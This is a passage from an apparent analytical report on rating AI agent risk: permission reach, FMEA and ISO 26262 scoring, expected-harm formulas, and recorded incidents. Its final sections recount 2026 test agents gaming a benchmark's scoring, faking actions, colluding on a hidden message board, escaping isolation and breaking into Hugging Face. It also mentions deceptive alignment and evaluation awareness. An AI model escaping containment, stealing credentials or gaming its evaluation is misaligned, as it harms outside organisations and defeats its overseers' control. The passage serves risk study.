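That reach depends on the agent's passwords and other credentials, its file permissions and network connections, and any services that will act on its behalf. A warning in the agent's instructions does not reduce that reach. In one incident the work describes, a company lost both a database and its backup because the agent held a credential that both systems accepted. If the backup had required a separate credential that the agent could not obtain, the agent could not have reached it.

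An agent may be able to reach more than its direct permissions show. Suppose an agent can read and send e-mail from a manager's account. If that account can be used to reset the manager's payroll password, the agent can also reach the payroll system and the money it pays out. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in AI agents, describes methods that map such connections as a graph and count every resource the agent can reach.

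Agents can also have permissions that nobody chose for them. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), which reports the concerns of people who govern AI in companies, describes agents that run with their creators' highest level of access. If a finance director creates an agent to summarise meetings, anyone who takes control of it may gain the director's full access.

Some of that access may go unused for years. Nagaraj and Lee compare it to unused credit at a bank. Borrowers in trouble often draw on their remaining credit before they default, so a bank counts part of that credit as money at risk. Similarly, an attacker may find and use permissions that the agent never needs in its normal work. Nagaraj and Lee call the share of unused access that becomes real exposure the "capability conversion factor" and expect it to be highest under stress.

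Suppose an agent normally uses 2,000 customer records but has permission to read 98,000 more. If an ordinary failure exposes the 2,000 records and 1% of the unused ones, the total is about 3,000. If an attacker can expose half of the unused records as well as the 2,000, the total is 51,000. The share of unused records that would be exposed is hard to estimate in advance, but a firm can avoid most of the problem by removing permissions the agent does not use.

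A firm can also cap the total reach. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives each resource a weight from 0 to 1 and each agent a budget. The agent can use a resource only if its permissions cover it and

weight of the resource ≤ budget − amount already spent.

Suppose an agent has a budget of 0.5 and has spent 0.2. It can still use a customer list with a weight of 0.3, but not a payment system with a weight of 0.6. If using the list spends the full 0.3, the agent has nothing left. Any agent it delegates work to gets no more permissions or remaining budget than the first agent has, so an attacker who takes over an agent further down the chain has no greater reach.

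This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the weights, which the firm's infrastructure assigns when it deploys the agents. A shared configuration file might get a weight of 0.05 because it looks minor, even though one bad edit could stop every server.

Tighter permissions also have a drawback. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an organisation that used agents internally for a year and reported that broad permissions turned small mistakes into large ones, while very narrow permissions led agents to make decisions without seeing enough of the system. This account and the one about the lost backup are both self-reports, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. One possible compromise is to let an agent read widely but change very little, though wide read access increases the harm if the agent leaks data.

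### What permissions leave out

An AI can do harm through persuasion without any special access. A chatbot with no tools cannot change records or move money, but a user may still follow its advice to stop taking a medicine. Williams and Yampolskiy warn that an AI that can only post on social media may seem harmless while damaging reputations and the quality of information. To estimate this influence, an analyst would have to count the people who see the output and judge how likely they are to act on it.

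Analysts also learn little from an AI system's permissions about the harm that follows when it stops working. A program that assigns ambulances may be able to write to only one table in a database, but patients could die if it freezes. An analyst can find this danger only by asking who depends on the program.

The number of records or systems also doesn't show how much harm each one could cause, which is why Nagaraj and Lee multiply blast radius by other factors. Access to a million public phone numbers may be less dangerous than access to the controls of one ventilator. For physical targets, energy level can partly indicate the potential harm, since permission to open a single valve is far more dangerous in a chemical plant than in a garden.

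### The two assessments of HAL

A knowledge gap can make every other estimate unreliable, because analysts have to rely on what they believe about the system. Williams and Yampolskiy illustrate this by rating HAL twice, once with knowledge of the killings and once as people understood it before the mission. They use four scales that run from 0 to 3:

| Property | Before the failure | After the failure |
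|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Complexity of goals | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Potential to escape confinement | 0 | 2 |
| How readily people treat it as human | 1 | 2 |

HAL did not change between the two assessments. The engineers had said it was perfectly safe, so its potential to escape got a 0. Nobody expected it to make secret plans or break protocol to avoid being switched off.

The difference affects the recommended safeguards. For a score of 2, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend standard cybersecurity, as if the AI were a weak human adversary, along with staff training and an ethics board. If a score might reach 3, they also recommend disconnecting the AI from outside networks, following strict rules for interacting with it and consulting AI safety experts. The earlier assessment would have led to the weaker measures. Even the stronger ones might not have saved the crew, because HAL's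 job gave it control of the whole ship.

The same misplaced trust that had left HAL largely unchecked also made the crew slow to realise that they needed to switch it off. The estimate of maximum damage, $10 billion and four lives, is more reliable because it assumes a malicious controller from the start and so does not depend on whether HAL is trustworthy. That makes it a valuable check on the other ratings when analysts understand the equipment better than the AI that controls it.

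Williams and Yampolskiy may have underestimated the knowledge gap. They rate it Low for life support because people understand the equipment well, but HAL, a novel AI, was running that equipment. Their definition of the gap covers the AI as well as the other technologies. If HAL counts as poorly understood, the gap is High for all three targets. The resulting rating rises from Low to Medium for life support and from Medium to High for navigation.

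Even a modest chance of misunderstanding a system can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose an analyst estimates that a failure will cost $1,000, but there is a 10% chance that the analyst has misunderstood the system and the real cost is $1 million. The expected cost is $100,900, almost all of it from the chance that the analyst is wrong. In that case, learning more about the system is worth far more than refining the $1,000 estimate.

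### How well people understand current AI

Bengio and colleagues report that researchers cannot reliably explain why AI models produce particular outputs, or give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Mature safety-critical industries, by contrast, often have to meet numerical reliability targets. Yet at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. This combination of wide use and limited understanding is a high knowledge gap by Williams and Yampolskiy's definition.

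If so, their table rates every low-energy use of these models as Medium damage that could reach future generations. That rating is too high for an agent that drafts marketing copy and probably too low for one that controls a bank's payments.

Testing should improve understanding of a system, but good test results do not guarantee safe behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models trained to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

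OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Marcus Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. The researchers took the opening of each real conversation, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They then compared these rates with what happened after release.

They also checked the predictions from one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this test predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the simulation did so 92% of the time. But the simulation's estimates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

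The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. The calculator behaviour is fairly mild. The study measured how often models misbehaved, not how much harm they did, so even a perfect forecast of this kind would leave severity unknown.

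Models can also tell most tests from real use. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. Many of the tests contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but its good behaviour there is less reassuring. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model may also be aware of a test without mentioning it.

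Rare failures are especially hard to find before release. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. But if 700 million people each had one conversation a week with systems that shared the fault, the failure would occur about 70 times a week.

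### Measuring what AI can do

Estimates of potential damage also depend on the AI's capabilities. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures capability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks a model can complete. In January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. If a model completed about half of those 31, its true success rate could, through chance alone, be anywhere from roughly a third to two-thirds.

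The times humans take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in these times could cut by about 30% the task length at which leading models succeed half the time, but it could not rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%. A ten-hour result might therefore mean seven hours, or only four. METR later warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

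METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse on work that required judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. The longer tasks address part of the shortage, but METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

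Tests can also overstate what AI does in practice. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. He cites OpenAI and Google data showing that AI completes much shorter tasks inside those companies than benchmark trends suggest. This is a reason to doubt forecasts of rapid progress, but a weaker reason to expect less damage, because an agent that can't finish a month-long project can still delete a database.

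Whether an AI agent can delete a database depends on its permissions, which many tests leave out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that benchmarks may omit the tools, users and combinations of components that determine how an AI behaves outside the benchmark. A safeguard can therefore pass every test without being tested with the permissions the agent will have in use.

Testing an agent with its real permissions could cause the harm that the testers want to prevent. OpenAI's researchers instead had a second model imitate the agent's tools, using about 120,000 records of their colleagues' work with a coding agent. At first, a judge model mistook the imitation for the real record 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the imitator the original code, past tool responses and read-only access to some services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what random guessing would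 produce.

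## Combining the factors into a rating

After rating a system on factors such as time delay, observability and correctability, an analyst has to decide how to use the ratings. Williams and Yampolskiy match certain patterns of ratings to safeguards. Engineers in older industries usually combine their ratings into a score or a safety level. Nagaraj and Lee estimate the expected harm in dollars.

### Rules that attach safeguards to ratings

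Williams and Yampolskiy give seven rules. The table applies them to Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

| Pattern of ratings | Recommended measure | Does Tay match? |
|---|---|---|
| Very short time delay with poor observability or attention, unless the effects are trivial | Oversight component or monitoring protocol | Yes: a delay of seconds, and 1 out of 5 for observability |
| Low correctability in a system that cannot go offline | Non-AI backup | No: Microsoft could take it offline |
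| System accident risk of Medium or higher | Less complexity and more centralised control around the AI | Yes: Catastrophic |
| Significant damage possible to bystanders or future generations | Ethics committee | No: Low damage, reaching only users |
| High maximum damage | Conventional safeguards and human oversight | Yes, according to their discussion |
| At least 2 out of 3 for autonomy, complexity of goals, potential to escape or how readily people treat the AI as human | Cybersecurity as if against a weak human adversary, staff training, ethics board | Yes: 2 for autonomy and 2 for being treated as human |
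| A possible 3 on any of those four scales | Isolation from outside networks, strict rules for interaction, ethics board, expert advice | No |

Based on these results, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend that a person check each tweet and that Microsoft consult an ethics board. The human check covers several rules. It adds oversight, and they argue that it also makes the complexity manageable, because a skilled person can predict social interactions more easily. They do not discuss treating Tay as a weak human adversary or training the staff, although users had manipulated Tay with methods normally aimed at people, such as indoctrination.

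Tay scores 2 out of 5 for correctability, which is oddly low for a system that could be switched off without loss. It would get the same recommendations with a 5, because the backup rule applies only to systems that cannot go offline.

The rules do not show which problem is most urgent. The Roomba has a delay of seconds, weeks between checks and a Medium system accident risk, so it matches the rules on oversight and complexity, as Tay does. An analyst could exempt it from the oversight rule because its effects are mostly trivial, but the complexity rule has no such exception.

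Williams and Yampolskiy also leave "very small", "poor", "low" and "high" undefined. They believe their framework strikes a balance between being too rigid and too subjective, and the same fixed cut-offs would not suit both a chatbot and a nuclear plant. But an analyst who wants to avoid an expensive safeguard can often do so by calling a 2 "moderate".

One clear advantage of this approach over a single score is that a dangerous combination, such as a short delay with poor observability, triggers a safeguard however good the other ratings are. In a total or an average, good ratings elsewhere can hide the combination.

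### Multiplying ranks

Aerospace companies and carmakers have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to look for weaknesses before anything goes wrong. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe how it works. A team maps a process, lists the ways each step could fail, and gives every failure three ranks, usually from 1 to 10. It then multiplies them:

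risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A high rank for detection means the failure is hard to detect. The team uses the products to decide which failures to work on.

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies the method to an AI that looks for lesions in scans of cancer patients. One failure gets 8 for severity. It gets 10 for detection because staff would be unlikely to notice it. Another gets 5 for severity and only 3 for detection, because its faulty output would be fairly easy to recognise. If the two failures were equally frequent, the product for the first would be more than five times as high.

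The products can mislead because the ranks only put failures in order. A failure with a severity of 10 is worse than one with a severity of 5, but nothing in the scale makes it twice as bad. Compare two failures:

- The first is catastrophic but rare and easy to detect: 10 × 2 × 2 = 40.
- The second is moderate on every scale: 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

The team would work on the second failure first. Whether that is right depends on how much each point represents, which can differ even when the ranks are the same. Suppose each extra point for occurrence doubles the frequency, and each extra point for detection doubles the chance of missing the failure. The second failure then gets past the staff 16 times as often. If each point of severity also doubles the harm, the first failure does 64 times as much harm when it happens, so its expected harm is four times as high. If each point of severity adds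 only 50%, the first failure does about 11 times as much harm when it happens, so the second has the higher expected harm and should come first.

The spacing of the scales matters. In the medical example, occurrence runs from below 0.01% to above 5%. If ten ranks divide that range into equal ratios, each step roughly doubles the frequency. But moving from rank 1 to rank 2 doubles the product, while moving from rank 9 to rank 10 raises it by only 11%.

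Shebl and colleagues list further oddities, drawing on earlier criticism by the engineer Bowles. The 1,000 possible combinations of ranks give only 120 different products, and the highest is 1,000 while the next is 900. A one-point increase in a rank can also change the product by very different amounts, depending on the other two ranks. Raising the severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 if the other ranks are both 8, but raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 24 if they are 3 and 8.

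Risk matrices can also rank dangers in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example from the risk analyst Anthony Cox and colleagues, based on a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The matrix rates the first Medium, because each leak is negligible, and the second High. But the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. An AI that makes a tiny billing error thousands of times a day could get too low a rating for the same reason.

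Krisper also objects that a better rank for detection can greatly reduce the product without reducing the hazard. That goes too far if detection lets someone prevent the harm, but FMEA has no separate rank for correctability. If an agent sends an irreversible payment and it appears in the log a second later, a team that gives the failure a 1 for easy detection would get a misleadingly low product.

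AI researchers have started to borrow the method. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies it to deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to trick its human reviewers during training and later takes harmful actions to achieve its own goals. The paper describes the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, and concludes that the failure is extremely critical. But if these were ranked 10, 2 and 10, their product would be 200, lower than the 216 for a failure ranked 6 on every scale. The paper's verbal rating is more sensible than a rating based on that product.

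### How the car industry rates hazards

The car-safety standard ISO 26262 adds ranks instead of multiplying them. The assessor imagines a failure in a particular driving situation and rates three things:

- **Severity.** The classes run from S1, for light and moderate injuries, to S3, for deaths and injuries that people may not survive, as listed in Sphinx-Needs' *Demo page details*, a sample analysis from a documentation tool.
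- **Exposure.** This is how often drivers are in the situation, from E1 (less than once a year for most of them) to E4 (almost every drive).
- **Controllability.** This is how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm, from C1 for the easiest cases to C3 for the hardest.

In the tables that Krisper reproduces, a total of 6 or less requires no special safety level. Totals of 7, 8, 9 and 10 give levels A, B, C and D, and the development requirements for the part become much stricter with each level. A potentially fatal failure in an everyday situation that drivers could hardly control scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or level D. If drivers could easily control it, the total would be 8, or level B.

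Adding the ranks is more defensible here than multiplying them. Krisper describes the scales as logarithmic, which means each step multiplies the underlying quantity. Adding ranks then roughly corresponds to multiplying the quantities, just as 2 + 3 = 5 corresponds to 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. This works only if a step represents about the same ratio on every scale, which is hard to establish for severity, where one step separates a serious injury from a death.

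The rating determines how much effort the manufacturer must put into preventing the failure, but it does not include how often the part fails. The standard therefore comes close to rating severity alone, meaning how much harm a failure would do, allowing for the chance that it happens at a bad moment and that nobody can control it.

Small differences in judgement can still change the rating and, with it, the development effort. Krisper points out that exposure rank E2 covers situations that arise "a few times a year" and E3 those that arise once a month or more, so it is unclear where eight times a year belongs. Assessors may also measure exposure by how long a situation lasts instead of how often it occurs, which can lead to an entirely different rank. Lowering a borderline rating from D to C can halve the development effort, which gives a manufacturer a reason to prefer the lower rating.

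Automation makes controllability harder to judge. Monkhouse, in a thesis on the safety of automated driving, argues that engineers need to re-examine controllability when a person and a machine share control. For example, a self-driving car might fail to recognise a pedestrian, as Uber's test car did in Tempe. Pedestrians are near the road on almost every drive, and hitting one can be fatal. An assessor who assumes that an alert operator will easily brake in time rates the failure C1, which leads to level B, while one who expects the operator to be looking at a phone rates it C3, which leads to level D. The standard has no separate rating for human attention, so the level depends on what the assessor assumes about the operator.

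### Expected harm

Nagaraj and Lee use quantities instead of ranks, which avoids the problem of multiplying them. They adapt a formula that banks use for loans, in which the expected loss is the probability that the borrower defaults, times the share of the debt the bank would lose, times the amount owed. A 2% chance of default on a $1 million loan, with 40% of the money lost, gives an expected loss of $8,000. For an AI agent, the formula becomes

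expected harm = P(harmful action) × severity after recovery × blast radius.

The probability grows with the number of steps the agent takes before a review. Severity after recovery is the harm per unit within the blast radius, such as a record or account, multiplied by one minus recoverability.

Multiplying the factors' averages gives the average harm only if the factors vary independently. Suppose all three factors equal 1 in half of an agent's sessions and 2 in the other half. Each factor averages 1.5, and 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 3.4. But the harm is 1 in half of the sessions and 8 in the rest, so the true average is 4.5.

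In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an attack worsens all three factors at once. The chance of a harmful financial action rises from 0.4% to 18% per step, recoverability falls from 0.85 to 0.25, and the blast radius grows by a factor of 2.5. Under the formula, these changes raise the expected recoverable loss over a 12-step session about 240-fold. Attacks affect only 3% of sessions, so they change each factor's average modestly.

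Multiplying the separate averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session. The joint calculation, which finds the loss in each session before averaging, gives $1,775, or 2.1 times as much. The size of the gap depends on settings that Nagaraj and Lee chose for illustration, but the product of the averages is too low whenever the same event worsens every factor.

The same mistake is easy to make with ranks. A team that scores occurrence and detection under ordinary conditions may miss that an attacker both causes more failures and hides them. Krisper lists correlated factors as a general problem of risk scoring, and notes that analysts who use quantities instead of ranks can at least test for correlation statistically.

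### One coding agent, rated both ways

Suppose a coding agent can change 10,000 customer records, and each damaged record costs the firm $50. Each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, and the agent takes 100 steps before anyone reviews its work. The firm detects half of all failures in time and can repair 80% of those, so recoverability is 0.4. For each run of 100 steps:

- The chance of a harmful action is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.
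- Severity after recovery is $50 × (1 − 0.4) = $30 a record.
- Expected harm is 0.0952 × $30 × 10,000, or about $28,600.

The firm then limits the agent to 500 records. It also improves its alarms and backups. It now detects 90% of failures in time and can repair 95% of those, which raises recoverability to 0.855. Expected harm falls to 0.0952 × $7.25 × 500, or about $345. The table shows the effect of each change separately.

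| Change | Recoverability | Records within reach | Expected harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 10,000 | $28,600 |
| Better detection and repair | 0.855 | 10,000 | $6,900 |
| Narrower access | 0.4 | 500 | $1,430 |
| Both | 0.855 | 500 | $345 |

Narrower access helps more here and may also be cheaper. To get the same result through reliability alone, the firm would have to reduce the agent's harmful steps from one in 1,000 to about one in 21,000.

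Williams and Yampolskiy's rules give the agent a 2 for autonomy because it pursues goals through repeated interaction with its environment. Its commands reach the database within seconds. Suppose someone checks its work once a day, and that it has medium coupling and moderately complex interactions, which make its system accident risk Medium. The rules then call for oversight, a simpler design with more central control, cybersecurity measures, staff training and an ethics board. They also call for conventional safeguards if $500,000 counts as high maximum damage.

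After the improvements, the maximum damage is $25,000, so the firm might drop the conventional safeguards, though the limit on access may be one of those safeguards. The other recommendations stay the same, even though expected harm has fallen by almost 99%. The delay is still seconds and the check is still daily, so even better observability would not remove the need for oversight.

The rules cover dangers that this calculation leaves out, because the formula counts only harms that the analyst has already thought of. Rating the coupling, for example, would prompt the analyst to ask which other programs use the customer records. One of them might use a corrupted address and send somebody's medical letter to a stranger. A firm could sensibly use the rules to look for missing safeguards and the formula to compare the safeguards it is considering.

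### What the averages hide

The original coding agent's cost of $28,600 per run is an average. If each repair either works completely or fails, about 94% of runs cost nothing and about 6% cost $500,000. A large company could treat these losses as a running cost, but the first one might put a small company out of business.

The average also depends heavily on conditions the firm may never have seen. Suppose 1% of runs come under an attack that raises the chance of a harmful step to 5% and cuts recoverability to 0.25. If the limit of 500 records holds, expected harm for the improved agent rises from $345 to about $530. If the attacker gets around the limit and reaches all 10,000 records, expected harm rises to about $4,070, nearly all of it from the attacked runs. An analyst should therefore find out whether the limit would withstand an attack before refining the other numbers.

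Nagaraj and Lee's simulation has a similar pattern. The average loss is $1,775, but one session in 100 loses more than $16,764 and one in 1,000 loses more than $373,084. Attacked sessions make up 98% of the worst 1%.

They also took a set of controls that was acceptable under ordinary assumptions and tested it against a stronger attacker. Doubling the rate of attacks broke the limits on both financial losses and catastrophes, while a larger blast radius broke only the financial limit. Moderately worsening all the factors together broke every limit, with harm at 1.5 to 2.3 times the permitted amount. An analyst who varies one factor at a time could miss this combined effect.

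Using $50 for every record, as the coding example does, also counts a leaked medical history and a misspelled name as equally bad. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible rate for converting exposed records, lost money and broken rules into one another, and that choosing one hides a value judgement in a constant.

Nagaraj and Lee therefore set a separate limit for each kind of harm and look for combinations of controls that meet all the limits, so that a good result on money can't cancel out a bad one on privacy. With two controls, review and reversal, 53% of the combinations they tried were acceptable, falling to 38% against an attacker 1.5 times as strong. They would have the departments responsible for finance, privacy and compliance set the limits, and a risk committee or the board decide on any trade-offs between them.

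### Do different assessors agree?

A rating is of limited use if it depends mainly on who assigns it. Williams and Yampolskiy report no test in which several people applied their framework to the same system. The most relevant evidence is about FMEA, and most of it comes from hospitals.

In 2009, two groups of staff from the same British hospital trust separately analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The groups reached different conclusions about both the possible failures and their severity, according to a summary by AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research.

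Shebl and colleagues then compared the groups' results with three years of incident reports. The groups had foreseen the kind of failure involved in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, which neither group had listed. The groups mostly gave severities of 5 to 7, while the people who reported the incidents said they caused little or no harm. That difference may be smaller than it looks, because the groups were imagining what could happen and tended to assume the worst. Staff also do not report every incident. Still, both groups overlooked missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, and no method of combining scores could have corrected that omission.

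Some disagreement reflects real differences between workplaces. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* reports that two institutions using the same equipment for a type of radiotherapy shared only 6 of their 20 highest-ranked failures, and attributes this mainly to differences in how they carried out the treatment. Professional background also seems to matter. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, raters agreed less once the analysis included a second professional group, possibly because medical physicists and radiation therapists understand quality checks differently.

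People may agree more on broad categories. One team, described in *2014 AAPM Spring Clinical Meeting* (2014), gave varying scores to 81 steps of a process, then sorted the steps into high, intermediate and low risk. After discussing the result, the team wanted to move only ten steps. This partly supports Williams and Yampolskiy's use of three levels for coupling. However, the team was reviewing its own scores, so the result is weak evidence that a separate team would have agreed.

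Published scores can also hide disagreement. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored each failure independently, and the team then settled their differences by discussion without recording them. Failures whose three scores had a product of 100 or more were evaluated further. A one-point change in a single score can therefore determine whether a failure gets that evaluation, since 4 × 5 × 5 is 100 but 4 × 5 × 4 is 80.

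Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues write in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* that hazard ratings in the automotive, aviation and process industries also have problems with both validity and reliability. Using language models to produce the ratings does not yet solve these problems. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of such tools, finds that language models estimate severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently and that people need to check the results.

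Analysts who use the expected-harm formula can disagree just as widely. If one analyst's estimates for all three factors are twice as high as another's, their results differ by a factor of eight. But they can settle part of the dispute by counting the records the agent can reach or timing a restoration from backup. They can't use measurement to settle whether a system deserves a 2 or a 3 for observability when the scale defines only its endpoints.

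## What recorded incidents show

Real failures let analysts check ratings they would otherwise have to take on trust. Between May and September 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had acted beyond the limits set for them. In the best documented case, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

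OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. OpenAI meant all of them to work separately and without internet access.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after spending six days at the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

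No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and many of the 898 are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and found one another through an internal service they all used. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The agents had already worked out the answers and could have cheated without attacking anyone, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI would check how they had got the answers.

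Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, calculates from OpenAI's figures that the 198 unsolved tasks were about 47 times as likely as the others to come up on the agents' message board. That helps explain why the agents misbehaved, but not how much damage followed. For that, the timeline is more useful (all times are UTC):

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
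|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another during training and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw both around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the internal service | Staff followed up a security alert and found the message board, but advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
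| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11 July | Read secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 and ran their own commands there at 16:07 | |
| 13 July | Lost their access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the test at 17:37 |
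| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and then made it public |

The agents ran code on 41 of the worker programs that process Hugging Face's datasets. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its computers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also collected passwords and keys for Hugging Face's databases, private network and staff messaging. They proposed a change to its source code, but the change never took effect. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or on its products, and gives no figure for the cost to either company. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

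### Noticing is not enough

The detection lag in this incident depends on which failure we count. OpenAI took nine days to recognise that its agents had entered Hugging Face on 11 July. If the failure began when the agents reached the internet on 8 July, eleven and a half days passed before the alert of 19 July, which was about something else the agents were doing. Hugging Face cut the agents off about two days after they got in, a week before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

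The main problem, which these figures don't capture, is that OpenAI's staff had seen the behaviour much earlier. About 46 days before the break-in, a team observed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, only a day after the agents had taken control of the internal service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

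Unlike Knight Capital's staff, OpenAI's staff read their warning. They noticed the takeover within about a day and traced it to the right test, but decided the test could continue. Williams and Yampolskiy's framework has no rating for whether the person who sees a problem will treat it as one or has the authority to stop the system.

OpenAI has since set a rule that staff should pause an activity if they receive a severe alert about it and can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds. The rule would presumably have stopped the test on 27 June, since the staff had confirmed that the activity was real. It will also stop some harmless tests, and OpenAI does not estimate how many.

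### The other factors

The agents moved slowly enough for a person to end the test, but no one knew that it was necessary. The agents reached the internet about three days before they got anything out of Hugging Face, and another 11 hours passed before they ran a command there. They then moved faster, and had administrator access to several clusters within 13 hours of that first command.

Observability is harder to score. The agents wrote to one another in words and reasoned openly about cheating, so the evidence existed, but OpenAI had aimed its monitoring of written reasoning mostly at coding agents that its staff used, not at tests like this one. OpenAI believes its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though the people who made that estimate already knew what to look for.

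The evidence was also far too long for anyone to read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), so they used roughly $400,000 of computing credits to have AI agents search them. About 7% of the records contained actions that the agents had faked to fool the test's scoring. Every fake the investigators found was a small experiment, but larger or better fakes would have been harder to find.

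The failure was only partly correctable. On 19 July, OpenAI took its first steps to stop the test five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, the agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from the company's own store. OpenAI reported that the research model's family was shut down by 23 July, but then found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July. Changing passwords and rebuilding computers undid much of the access, but nobody can make copied code and data private again.

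The repair in early July was also incomplete. The agents were back on the internet within about two days of the rebuild. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and tools that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control. A team that restores a service without finding what an agent left in it may face the same failure again.

Coupling made the incident much worse, but an analyst would probably have scored it low because the agents had no connection on paper. Through the message board, a discovery by one agent became available to hundreds. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them there. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that an agent probably could not have achieved alone,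 partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

Both routes described in the discussion of cascades were therefore possible. Nearly all the agents shared a model, so they tended to respond to an impossible task in the same way, and they also recruited one another. The records don't show how much each route contributed. Running the same test with the message board blocked would help separate their effects.

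An analyst would also have put maximum damage close to zero if they assumed that the isolation would hold, but would have had to consider everything on the internet if they assumed that it might fail. The actual harm was well below what a malicious person could have done with the same access, which fits Williams and Yampolskiy's view of maximum damage as an upper limit. It stayed there because the agents were looking for clues about scoring, which did not require destroying anything, and because Hugging Face shut them out, not because of any OpenAI safeguard. Many of the agents' runs had also ended at once early on 12 July, for reasons that the investigators could not determine.

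### Three other cases

The table compares the break-in with three other incidents from the same months. The information on those three comes from Bouke, who describes them in far less detail.

| Incident | Began | Developer or tester noticed | Disclosed | What limited the harm | What made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | The agents' narrow aim, and Hugging Face's response | Warnings that led to no pause, and a shared message board |
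| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 24 September | Possibly the kind of data on the site | 54 days without detection |
| Anthropic's security tests | From April | Not given | 30 July | In one case, the model stopped itself | Misconfigured tests that could reach real organisations |
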